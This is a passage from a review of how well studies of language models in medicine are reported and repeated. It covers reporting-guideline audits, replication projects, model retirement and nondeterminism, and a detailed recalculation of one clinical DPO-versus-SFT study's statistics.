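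*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT, an older reporting guideline. Reporting had improved steadily since CONSORT was introduced but was still incomplete. The study had no comparison group of trials without a guideline, so other changes in medical publishing could account for some of the improvement.

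Language models are not always reliable auditors. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested 16 models on 150 trial reports that experts had already checked. The best models agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.28. The experts had marked 69.7% of the items as reported, so a program that marked every item as reported would have been right about 70% of the time. The paper also gives one of its best models a macro F1 of 0.634, with a macro precision of 0.699 and a macro recall of 0.496. Neither formula for macro F1 can give more than 0.58 with those values, so the 0.634 is either a mistake or a different kind of F1. The audit of 21,041 reports was more careful. The researchers filtered answers by the model's confidence, had experts validate the results and dropped four items that the model handled badly. The audit's trend is probably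 more trustworthy than its exact percentages, as long as the model made similar mistakes on old and new papers.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examined 53 studies of models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. The studies that used conventional statistics reported only 38% of the original TRIPOD's items on average, even though the guideline was at least five years old by then. The studies that used machine learning reported 28% of the items in TRIPOD's AI version, but that version came out in 2024, so many of their authors probably couldn't have used it.

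Enforcing a guideline may matter more than publishing it. According to the CLAIM review, journals in radiology and medical imaging rarely required authors to use an AI guideline. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes reporting guidelines as a requirement at many journals. A fair test would compare journals that enforce TRIPOD-LLM with similar journals that don't, using papers submitted before and after the rule took effect, but none of the audits above does this.

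Some authors have begun to cite the new guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots for cancer patients and their carers. One cited TRIPOD-LLM, and none gave its prompts in full.

### What a completed checklist can't show

Gallifant and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM "is not a quality appraisal tool". A team can follow it exactly and still run a weak study. The hospital team, for example, could compare its DPO model only with a badly prompted base model. It would satisfy item 7e by describing this comparison in full, even though the comparison would greatly exaggerate the benefit of tuning.

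Three studies from July 2026 followed the CHART reporting guideline but had limited designs. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions about irritable bowel syndrome* was designed and reported "in accordance with" CHART, but it collected only one response to each question from each model and didn't test whether the models would give the same answers again. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions about rectal prolapse* has almost the same design, with 15 questions and 75 responses. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, about a foreskin condition, also used 15 questions. It followed CHART "where the available study records permitted" and had no documented protocol, so readers can't check whether the researchers changed their plans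 after seeing the results. All three papers are fairly open about their methods, so these limits are easy to find, but a reader who sees only that a paper followed CHART may assume its evidence is stronger than it is.

A checklist item can have a page number beside it and still be incomplete. In the CHART checklist in *Appendix A*, the authors entered page 4 for the names and versions of the five chatbots they tested, but their diagram lists one as "Copilot (version not specified)". They marked the item on a reference standard as not applicable, because the study didn't have one, and recorded no repeat queries. An audit that only counted filled-in boxes would overlook the missing version and might leave the reference-standard item out of its calculation.

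A checklist also can't establish that a paper's claims are true. If the hospital team reports that two physicians rated every reply separately and agreed at a kappa of 0.80, item 7d is complete even if the second physician never saw the replies. Editors would need the individual ratings to check. TRIPOD-LLM only requires authors to say whether and how others can get the data, so "available on request" is enough, and Baldeo's case showed that an author can refuse such a request.

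Papers that follow reporting guidelines can also contain honest mistakes. The radiology audit followed PRISMA, the main guideline for systematic reviews, and its authors registered their protocol in advance, but it was still published with the wrong denominators. Readers can detect them by dividing 39 by 124, because the authors printed the counts beside the percentages.

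## Attempts to repeat published results

Most systematic attempts to repeat language model studies come from language technology and software engineering, not medicine or law. Many failed before anyone collected a new result, because the original files were missing or a company had withdrawn the model. Where teams managed to repeat a study, the results ranged from almost identical to reversed.

### Three ways to repeat a study

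In the earlier example, physicians accepted 78% of a DPO-tuned model's replies to patients and 70% of the original model's. A second team could check this result by rerunning the analysis, finding new raters, or testing the claim on new cases or another model.

To rerun the analysis, the team runs the same code on the saved replies and ratings. It should get exactly 78% and 70%. If it doesn't, the paper may contain a mistake, or the authors may have shared the wrong files. A successful rerun shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that DPO helps. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) comes with saved prompts and outputs, so anyone can recalculate its tables offline. The researchers treat any new request to the model as a replication attempt, because the company that runs the model may have changed it.

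The team repeats the ratings by showing the same replies to other physicians. Suppose these physicians accept 60% of the preference-tuned model's replies and 52% of the comparison model's. They are stricter than the first panel, but the 8-point gain holds. If the gain disappeared, the original result might have depended on who the raters were, on vague instructions or on chance.

The team tests the claim more widely by tuning a different model or using messages from another hospital. If DPO brings no gain there, the first paper's claim may still hold for its own model and patients, but it doesn't generalize.

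Researchers use "reproducible" and "replicable" in conflicting ways, so readers need to check the meaning in each paper. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the example, 78% is a value, the tuned model's lead is a finding, and "DPO improves replies to patients" is a conclusion. The stricter physicians reproduced the finding but not the values.

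### How few human evaluations can be repeated

ReproHum, a project with about 20 partner laboratories, set out to learn what makes human ratings reproducible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that the team had trouble finding studies to repeat. The team started with 177 papers published from 2018 to 2022 in a leading language-technology conference and journal, then dropped 61, mostly because they contained no new human evaluation. This left 116.

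Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for another team to repeat the ratings. The researchers emailed every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Only 20 authors sent enough material to continue, and the researchers got all the details they needed for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. When authors couldn't help, it was most often because they had left the position in which they did the work, usually as graduate students, and the files had not been kept.

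In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers. They found both the outputs and the form that raters had filled in for only one paper, which is consistent with the estimate, though the sample is tiny. The number of raters was clear in 14 of the 26 experiments these papers described, and the instructions were clear in only 3. Mei and colleagues' audit suggests that papers from 2024 and 2025 still leave out many of these details.

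ReproHum excluded studies that relied on specialists such as doctors, so its percentages don't apply directly to medical research. Studies with physician raters are probably harder to repeat because physicians' time is expensive and privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing patient records.

The team chose six experiments to repeat and soon found flaws in five. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) later reported flaws in all six. In one experiment, a program meant to count the factual errors that raters had marked kept only the last error in each sentence. In another, the researchers discarded ratings that were too far from the middle. If four people rated a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0, this rule removed the 2 and the 0, leaving two ratings that agreed perfectly.

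A published script contained a different mistake, which would have shown raters one system's outputs twice and left out another's. The authors said they introduced it when they documented the code after the experiment. A second team that ran the script would have got a different result, even though the original study had used the right outputs.

Readers couldn't have found most of these flaws from the papers alone. Thomson and colleagues cite a similar pattern in medicine. Among clinical trials submitted to an anaesthesia journal, a reviewer found flaws in 44% of those with data on individual patients and 2% of those without.

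### What the repeats found

ReproHum's laboratories and other teams have since repeated many evaluations, usually one rated quality at a time. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) collected the results in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Their main measure, CV*, is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), corrected for small samples and calculated after shifting the scale to start at zero. For two results, it is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average. For example, one system's average readability was 4.71 out of 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. On a scale from 0 to 4, these become 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so CV* is 26%.

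The researchers also counted how many pairs of systems kept the same order. The table shows the eight repeats from 2025, which covered six original experiments.

| What people rated | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning (two repeats) | 4.1% | 6 of 6 both times |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 25.9% | 3 of 3 |
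| Whether a change of style kept the meaning | 29.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries (two repeats) | 33.9% | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 58.7% | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original study. The readability scores all fell, but the order did not change. In the test of changes in style, the system with the highest score in the original study had the lowest in the repeat. This repeat preserved the order of 6 of the 15 pairs of systems, while random ordering would preserve about 7 on average.

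The test of factual errors is the most relevant to medicine. Two people looked for mistakes in definitions written by three systems, and an error counted only if both saw one. In the original study, they found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions. In the repeat, two other people found them in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems had vanished. The organizers also gave the task to LLM judges, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%. They concluded that the original was more likely to be right and that the new raters may have been an unusual pair. The clinical decision support studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed also used a median of two raters. Clinicians may agree more often about medicine than these raters did about science, but a panel of two gives little protection against an unusual rater.

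Between 2023 and 2025, teams repeated the ratings of 26 qualities. CV* was below 10% for 8 of them, between 10% and 30% for 13, and higher for 5. The organizers call these ranges good, medium and poor, but they based the ranges on the results themselves, so "good" means good by the standards of this field. CV* also exaggerates differences near the bottom of a scale. Average ranks of 1.38 and 1.27 give a CV* of 34%, while ratings of 4.81 and 4.70 out of 5 give only 3%, although the gap is the same.

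One of the 26 evaluations used clinical text. In it, 98 people in the original study and 40 in the repeat judged how easy simplified clinical letters were to understand. CV* was 6%. This is encouraging for studies of readability, but the raters were crowdworkers and didn't judge whether the letters were medically correct.

Evaluations with more raters tended to give more similar results when repeated. All but one of the evaluations with at least seven raters had a CV* below 23%. The two worst results, 85% and 150%, came from tasks in which people counted things, such as statements that contradicted the source data. Raters do much the same in studies that count hallucinations in clinical summaries. The number of raters may not fully explain these differences, since many of the large panels also had simpler tasks. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), a repeat of a fluency evaluation, tested some of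 these explanations by adding a broader range of raters, asking the same people again later and changing the definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task was probably ambiguous.

### Rerunning studies of commercial models

ReproHum repeated evaluations by human raters. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to rerun experiments on the models themselves. The experiments came from two 2024 conferences, and all concerned software tasks, such as translating programs from one programming language to another.

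| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reported experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used an OpenAI model | 69 |
| Seemed to come with complete code and data | 18 |
| Could be run | 5 |
| Results partly reproduced | 2 |
| Results fully reproduced | 0 |

The researchers ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results.

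One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs, averaged across the target languages. The repeat gave 46% to 55%. The paper didn't state which version of GPT-4 was used, so the gap could come from the version, the setup or a mistake in either study. Another paper had proposed a way of adding information to prompts so that models describe code better. In the repeat, this method beat the ordinary prompt for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. This failure is more serious than a changed score because the paper's main claim was that the method helps.

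The successful reproductions also need to be interpreted carefully. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, the precision of a single configuration ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. A published value of 75% fell within that range, but the range is wide enough that many other values would have too.

Most of the obstacles had little to do with language models. The teams had left out files, hadn't recorded which versions of other software they used, or had shared code with bugs. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 papers. Half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials failed to meet its requirements a year later. Unlike ReproHum, Angermeir and colleagues didn't ask the original authors for help, which might have made more than five studies repeatable.

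These numbers can't be applied to medicine, where a typical study has less code that could go missing but relies more on human raters. The closest medical equivalent appears to be a survey of which models researchers used, and it didn't rerun any studies. Neither ReproHum nor the software study covered legal research.

### Retired models and changed versions

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 61,077 biomedical abstracts. The researchers used a language model to extract the names of models from the abstracts, then compared the publication dates with the dates on which companies retired the models. They found 8,931 uses of models in 5,242 papers, counting each use in a paper separately.

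In 41.6% of cases, the model's developer had already retired it when the paper appeared or had scheduled it for retirement within two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out afterwards. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, which accounts for 28% of all uses, for retirement on 23 October 2026.

The 41.6% figure is probably too low. GPT-4o, the second most common model, had no announced retirement date, so the researchers counted it as safe. They also left out papers whose abstracts gave the model only as "ChatGPT", which is not enough to identify it. Only 12% of the uses involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

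Parts of a study can still be repeated after its model is retired. If the hospital team published all its model's replies, other physicians could rate them years later. But they couldn't ask the model new questions or find out how often it would have answered the same question differently.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care, points out that the name "GPT-4" has covered several versions that behaved differently. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Its results on American medical licensing questions also changed. An average over studies of "GPT-4" may therefore not match the performance of any single version.

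*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers fitted the medical guidelines better and others worse. Updates may not explain all of these changes, because a chatbot may also answer the same question differently on the same day. Researchers have to ask each question several times on each date to separate the effect of updates from this ordinary variation.

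### Different answers to the same question

Studies disagree about how much a chatbot's answers vary when researchers repeat a medical question. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Plus in Ophthalmology* reported a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95 between answers to the same questions asked three times. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, 14 of 16 answers received the same accuracy rating four days apart. But *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise on cancer treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. Another study in the review found 100% consistency for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define consistency, since two answers can earn the same rating while recommending different drugs.

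Many researchers set the temperature to zero, which should make the model pick the most probable next word every time. This reduces variation between runs but often doesn't remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the same prompts at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct, compared with 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced new text.

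Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured accuracy as well as wording, since new wording may be harmless if the answer stays the same. They ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The effect depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the logic puzzles but for only half of the college mathematics questions. Models were also less consistent when they wrote longer answers, which is a concern for studies of detailed replies to patients.

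The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same with the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then rounds the total of 1.008 to 1.01. A model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many questions the computer handles at once, none of which users of a commercial chatbot control.

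Tiny differences between setups can change which word a model writes when two words are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the model has written a different word, everything after it can change too.

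Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one model that reasons at length, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. With that standard deviation, at least two of the 12 scores must be 17 or more points apart, though Yuan and colleagues describe the result as "up to 9% variation". On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point. Hardware-related variation of that size couldn't explain the hospital's 8-point gain on 1,000 messages.

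More precise arithmetic removed the variation on AIME 2024 and nearly all of it on MATH-500. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes another fix, which makes the order of additions independent of how many questions the computer handles at once. This fix slows the main calculations by about 20% and works only if both teams use the same type of processor. For a commercial model, the practical solution is to ask each question several times and report the spread of results.

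Researchers who tune their own model face another source of variation, because training also involves random choices. Two DPO runs on the same preference pairs can produce models of different quality, so a team that trains only once can't tell a good method from a lucky run. *MeditronFO* (2026) trained a clinical model twice with the same recipe to show the size of this effect, and published the code, data and weights so other teams can repeat both the training and the test.

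### Whether to repeat a study after the model has gone

A reasonable objection to repeating old studies is that the money would be better spent on testing current models. Hospitals won't buy GPT-4 now, and its successors are much better, so nobody needs to know whether it really scored 80% on a test in 2023.

The objection is largely right about papers that only report a score for one model. It is weaker for papers that recommend a method, such as DPO on local preference pairs or a special kind of prompt. These methods are meant to be used on other models, so their benefits should hold there too. In the software study, the benefit of adding information to prompts did not hold for two of the three programming languages.

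Angermeir and colleagues also argue that old scores can't be treated as a lower limit for newer models, because some scores fell in their repeats. This is weak evidence, because the original papers didn't identify their models precisely enough to show that the repeats used newer ones. The results for thyroid nodules are more direct evidence, since some answers got worse over a year.

Johnson, Leung and Chan, whose meta-analysis Zhang had criticized, agreed in *Authors' Reply* (2026) that model versions matter, but pointed out that treatments are rarely identical across the studies in any health review. Two clinics that offer the same talking therapy don't hold identical sessions, yet researchers can still ask whether the therapy helps. The comparison works only if the studies record what they tested. Johnson and colleagues had extracted model versions and test dates where the original papers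 gave them.

The hospital team could prepare for its model's replacement by keeping the preference pairs, test messages and rating instructions. When the model is retired, the team can tune the successor in the same way and compare it with the untuned successor. If physicians accept 93% of the tuned model's replies and 85% of the untuned one's, the result supports the claim that DPO helps. If they accept 85% of both, the original gain may have been due to chance, which new ratings of the saved replies would help to reveal. Alternatively, the gain may have been real, but the new model already writes the kind of reply that DPO trained the old one to write. The original paper would then be right, but the hospital would have no reason to tune the new model.

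## One clinical DPO study checked line by line

Few medical papers compare DPO with SFT on the same data. Savage and colleagues did so in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2025, and they published enough detail for readers to recalculate many of their results. A single paper can't show how common its faults are in other papers.

### Design and main results

The team used two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v2. They trained each with SFT, then applied DPO to the best SFT version. They compared the untuned, SFT and DPO versions on four tasks:

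- Classification: in 200 short cases, tell a urinary tract infection from white blood cells in the urine without symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and three physicians edited them.
- Reasoning: answer 410 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, without seeing the answer options.
- Summarization: condense 300 synthetic hospital discharge notes into two or three sentences each.
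- Triage: sort 200 real messages from Stanford patients by urgency and by who should reply, a physician or a medical assistant.

| Task and measure | Llama 3 (untuned, SFT, DPO) | Mistral (untuned, SFT, DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Reasoning, accuracy | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries, average from 1 to 5 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
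| Who should reply, F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Urgency, F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The team concluded that SFT is enough for simple tasks and that DPO improves performance on complex ones. They suggested that SFT strengthens "simple word-association reasoning, whereas DPO enables deeper comprehension".

### What the study does well

The team chose training settings on one set of cases and reported results on another. They compared DPO with both the untuned model and SFT, so readers can see how much of the gain came before DPO.

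At least two physicians graded every reasoning answer, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 97.2% of the time. That figure can't refer to the 410 questions alone, since 398 agreements would be 97.1% and 399 would be 97.3%, but it fits the 2,460 answers from all six versions. The paper doesn't report kappa. The six versions averaged 28% correct, and two physicians who each marked 28% of answers correct would agree 60% of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.93. This is excellent agreement, though the graders had a reference answer to compare with. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which version had produced each answer.

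The team also lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 to allow for five comparisons. Because the team tested two models, there were ten comparisons between DPO and SFT, which would require a threshold of 0.005. Every gain from DPO that the team called significant also meets that threshold.

Finally, the team released its models and data for every task except triage, where the messages came from real patients.

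### Where the preferences came from

DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This study made its pairs from right and wrong answers, without anyone comparing two replies and choosing the better one. In the reasoning task, the preferred answer came from MedQA's key, and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. In the classification and triage tasks, the rejected answer was a wrong label. This is a legitimate use of DPO, and it avoids rewarding an answer for its tone. But we can infer little from the results about what would happen if a hospital tuned a model on its physicians' preferences between two acceptable replies.

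Thomas Savage, the first author, labelled all 2,400 triage messages himself, following written criteria. According to the author contributions, he also did the data analysis and helped write the code. A model that learned his labelling habits would score well even where other physicians would disagree with him. The team dropped the 600 messages that were ambiguous or needed no response. Clinics have to handle ambiguous messages, so the test was probably easier than real triage.

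GPT-4 wrote the preferred example summaries, and Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the results, and no physician rated them, so the higher ratings after DPO may only show that the summaries came to resemble GPT-4's own.

### Recalculating the reported numbers

The sizes of three datasets add up, but the classification set has 700 cases in the paper's table and 800 in its text. The 700 is probably a typo, because GPT-4 wrote 400 cases of each kind and the four parts of the set add up to 800. The abstract gives DPO's compute use as two to three times that of SFT, while the text gives two to four times. The two examples in the text work out at 2.5 and 3.2 times.

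For right-or-wrong tasks, the team used McNemar's test, which considers only the cases that exactly one of two models got right. If $b$ of these cases favour DPO and $c$ favour SFT, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

On the 410 reasoning questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 28% to 36% after DPO, or from about 115 correct answers to 148, so $b - c$ is about 33. The reported p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a test statistic of 8.8, so $b + c$, the number of questions that changed between right and wrong, is about 33²/8.8, or 124. Llama therefore got about 78 questions right only after DPO and about 45 right only before it. The accuracy figures allow any total from 33 to 263, so 124 is plausible. These counts also give a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 3 to 13 percentage points, which the paper doesn't report. The same calculation for Mistral gives a total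 of about 102 changed questions, which is also plausible.

One p-value in the classification task does not fit the reported scores. Llama's F1 fell from 0.98 with SFT to 0.95 with DPO, with a reported p-value of 0.55. If half of the 200 test cases were infections, the SFT version made 3 to 5 mistakes and the DPO version 9 to 11, and the highest p-value those counts allow is 0.42. But if the DPO version got eight cases wrong that the SFT version got right, and two right that the SFT version got wrong, the p-value would be 0.109, and five times 0.109 is 0.55. The team may have corrected for five comparisons twice, by multiplying its p-values by five and also lowering the significance threshold, when either would have been enough. If so, its evidence is stronger than it looks. The reasoning result for Llama would then be based on about 92 questions instead of 124, which is also plausible.

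The summaries are harder to check because the paper gives no standard deviations, and GRIM can't test two-decimal averages of 300 ratings. But the team used a paired t-test, which depends on how much each summary's rating changed. SFT raised Llama's average by 0.10 with a p-value of 0.005, so the change was about 2.8 standard errors. That makes the standard error about 0.035 and the standard deviation of the changes about 0.61 (0.035 × √300). DPO raised the average by a further 0.13 with a p-value below 0.001, which implies a standard deviation of at most 0.68. Changes in whole-number ratings that average 0.13 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.34, so the reported figures are possible. The standard deviation would be close to 0.68 if, for example, about 30% of the summaries gained a point and 17% lost one.

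### A higher F1 score and more missed urgent messages

The paper's p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares how many cases two models got right, but they are printed beside F1 scores. A significant p-value therefore shows a difference in accuracy, not in F1. The article's text also doesn't specify which class of message the triage F1 describes. It refers readers to an appendix for the sensitivity and specificity, but the list of appendices describes that file as Python code.

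The preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), contains both figures and the same F1 scores for urgency. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it did not flag. Llama's DPO version had a sensitivity of 63%. Even with no false alarms, its F1 score for urgent messages could be at most 2 × 0.63 / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.77, but the reported score is 0.91.

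All six urgency scores match the F1 for *non-urgent* messages if about 18% of the messages were urgent. They would also match if the preprint had swapped its two columns and 82% were urgent, but that share seems unlikely for an outpatient clinic. By this measure, a program that never flagged a message as urgent would score 0.90. The table applies the preprint's rates to 1,000 messages, of which 180 are urgent.

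| Version | Reported F1 | Urgent messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untuned | 0.81 | 20 | 246 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 0.79 | 43 | 254 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 0.91 | 67 | 82 |
| Mistral, untuned | 0.88 | 67 | 123 |
| Mistral, SFT | 0.87 | 65 | 139 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.85 | 43 | 180 |

The paper counts Llama's result as a significant improvement, but its DPO version missed more than three times as many urgent messages as the untuned model. It scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. Mistral's DPO version missed a third fewer urgent messages than its SFT version, but the paper counts this as no benefit. A clinic that worries most about missing urgent messages would probably rank the two results the other way round.

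The counts in the table are approximate, because the preprint's percentages don't quite fit a test set of 200. Correctly flagging 22 of the 36 urgent messages gives 61%, and flagging 23 gives 64%, so no model could have scored the reported 63%. The team may have calculated the percentages from a different number of messages, or left out answers that it couldn't score.

DPO did better at deciding who should reply. Llama sent 80% of the messages that physicians should have handled to a physician, up from 34% with SFT, but the share of assistants' messages that it sent to an assistant fell from 99% to 84%. For Mistral, the physicians' share rose from 25% to 64% and the assistants' share fell from 95% to 89%. The reported F1 scores are within 0.02 of those calculated from these rates for the medical assistants' class, if assistants should have handled about 30% of the messages. The paper gives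 Mistral's SFT score as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results, and the rates fit 0.52. Llama's SFT score is also 0.58, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

The gain looks less impressive compared with sending every message to a physician, which would have been right 70% of the time if 70% of the messages were for physicians. Under the same assumption, Llama was right an estimated 54% of the time with SFT and 81% with DPO, and Mistral was right only about 72% of the time with DPO.

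### The comparisons the team didn't report

The article doesn't report results for a carefully chosen prompt, a larger general model, extra SFT in place of DPO, or repeated training runs.

A better prompt might have helped the untuned models most. Before tuning, Llama scored only 7% on the reasoning questions, compared with Mistral's 22%, and some of that gap may have been due to the form of its answers. If so, the study overstates the gain from tuning, though the comparison between SFT and DPO is less affected. The team was already using GPT-4 to write and grade text, so it would have been an easy baseline. Without its score, a hospital can't tell whether tuning a small model was worth the effort.

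The missing SFT comparison matters more for the paper's main conclusion. Because the team applied DPO after SFT, the DPO versions had more training. The released models give some idea of how much more. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tsavage68 reports training *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT* for 1,000 steps, about one pass through the training questions, and then applying another 1,000 steps of DPO to that model to produce *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO*. The pages don't identify these as the versions in the paper, but if they are, the DPO version had twice as many training steps.

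A second pass of SFT might not have helped. The loss on held-out questions barely fell over the last 300 steps, from 0.3669 to 0.3666. But the learning rate was falling towards zero by then, which would flatten the curve anyway. In a separate run with a learning rate ten times as high, *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e5rate_SFT*, the loss ended almost as low, at 0.3681. This makes a large gain from more SFT less likely, but only testing the model's answers could rule it out.

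All three runs used the same random seed, 42. McNemar's test accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from training, so the p-value of 0.003 can't show whether a second DPO run would reach 36%.

A stranger result appears in the released summarization run *Summary_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_01beta_CSFTDPO*, where DPO favoured the preferred summary in only 14% of held-out pairs and the loss stuck at 0.5961. A run with a different β, *Summary_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO*, ended with the same loss and the same 14%. A pair of identical summaries always has a DPO loss of 0.693, whatever the model learns. If 86% of the pairs were identical and the model had learned the other 14% perfectly, the average loss would be 0.86 × 0.693, or 0.596.

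GPT-4 and Llama 2 would rarely write the same summary, so these runs probably used faulty pairs or data from another task. They may be unrelated to the published result. The first run used about 1,000 training pairs, while the paper reports 4,500, and the account also holds runs with 4500 in their names, such as *Summary4500_M2_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT*. Anyone who reuses the summarization data should first check it for identical pairs.

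### Whether DPO produced "deeper comprehension"

The team offered its explanation as a hypothesis, and the study didn't test it. The main evidence is that DPO helped with complex tasks but not with classification. But SFT had already brought classification to an F1 of 0.97 or 0.98, so DPO had almost no room to improve it. The same pattern would appear even if DPO helped equally with every kind of task.

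The preprint had a fifth task that fits the explanation poorly. Savage and colleagues asked the models to find the cause of low blood sodium in cases that differed only in three laboratory values. A model has to combine the numbers, which is hard to do by associating words. The untuned models had an F1 of 0.18. DPO reached 0.27 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, and neither result differed significantly from SFT. A program that always gave the same diagnosis would have a macro F1 of 0.17. The journal version leaves out this task, the only one on which neither method worked, although its correction for "5 total tasks" may still count it.

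The DPO run on reasoning questions suggests a more modest explanation. By the end, training had shifted probability towards the correct answer and away from the random wrong one in 83% of held-out pairs, but Llama's published DPO version still answered only 36% of the open questions correctly. Telling a right answer from one wrong answer is much easier than producing the right answer, and DPO trains the first skill directly. Similarly, *MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO greatly widened the probability gap between correct and incorrect answers in a medical model about one-eightieth the size of Llama 3 8B, but hardly changed its accuracy. The model's developers concluded that DPO had refined what it could already distinguish without adding new knowledge. DPO raised accuracy in the larger models, so the two cases are only partly alike.

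### Which conclusions hold up

| Conclusion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SFT is enough for a simple classification task | Supported for this task | Near-perfect scores, but on cases that GPT-4 wrote |
| Adding DPO after SFT improves answers to exam questions | Supported | Gains in both models, with physician grading and plausible p-values |
| Adding DPO helps decide who should reply to a message | Supported, with one physician's labels | Large gains in both models |
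| DPO itself caused these gains | Weakened | No extra SFT and no repeated runs |
| DPO improves summaries | Weakened | GPT-4 wrote the preferred examples and graded the results |
| DPO improves urgency triage | Weakened | No gain in F1 for Mistral, and Llama missed more urgent messages |
| DPO enables deeper comprehension | Untested | No experiment separates this from simpler explanations |
| The results extend to larger models | Untested | Neither model had more than 8 billion parameters |
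| DPO could reduce diagnostic errors and make care fairer | Untested | No clinician used the models to treat patients |

None of these checks shows misconduct. The conflicting numbers look like editing mistakes, and the team may have dropped the fifth task for an ordinary reason such as length. The preprint that includes that task is still public, and so are the sensitivity figures that count against the urgency result.

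## What the literature can support when a model is to be deployed

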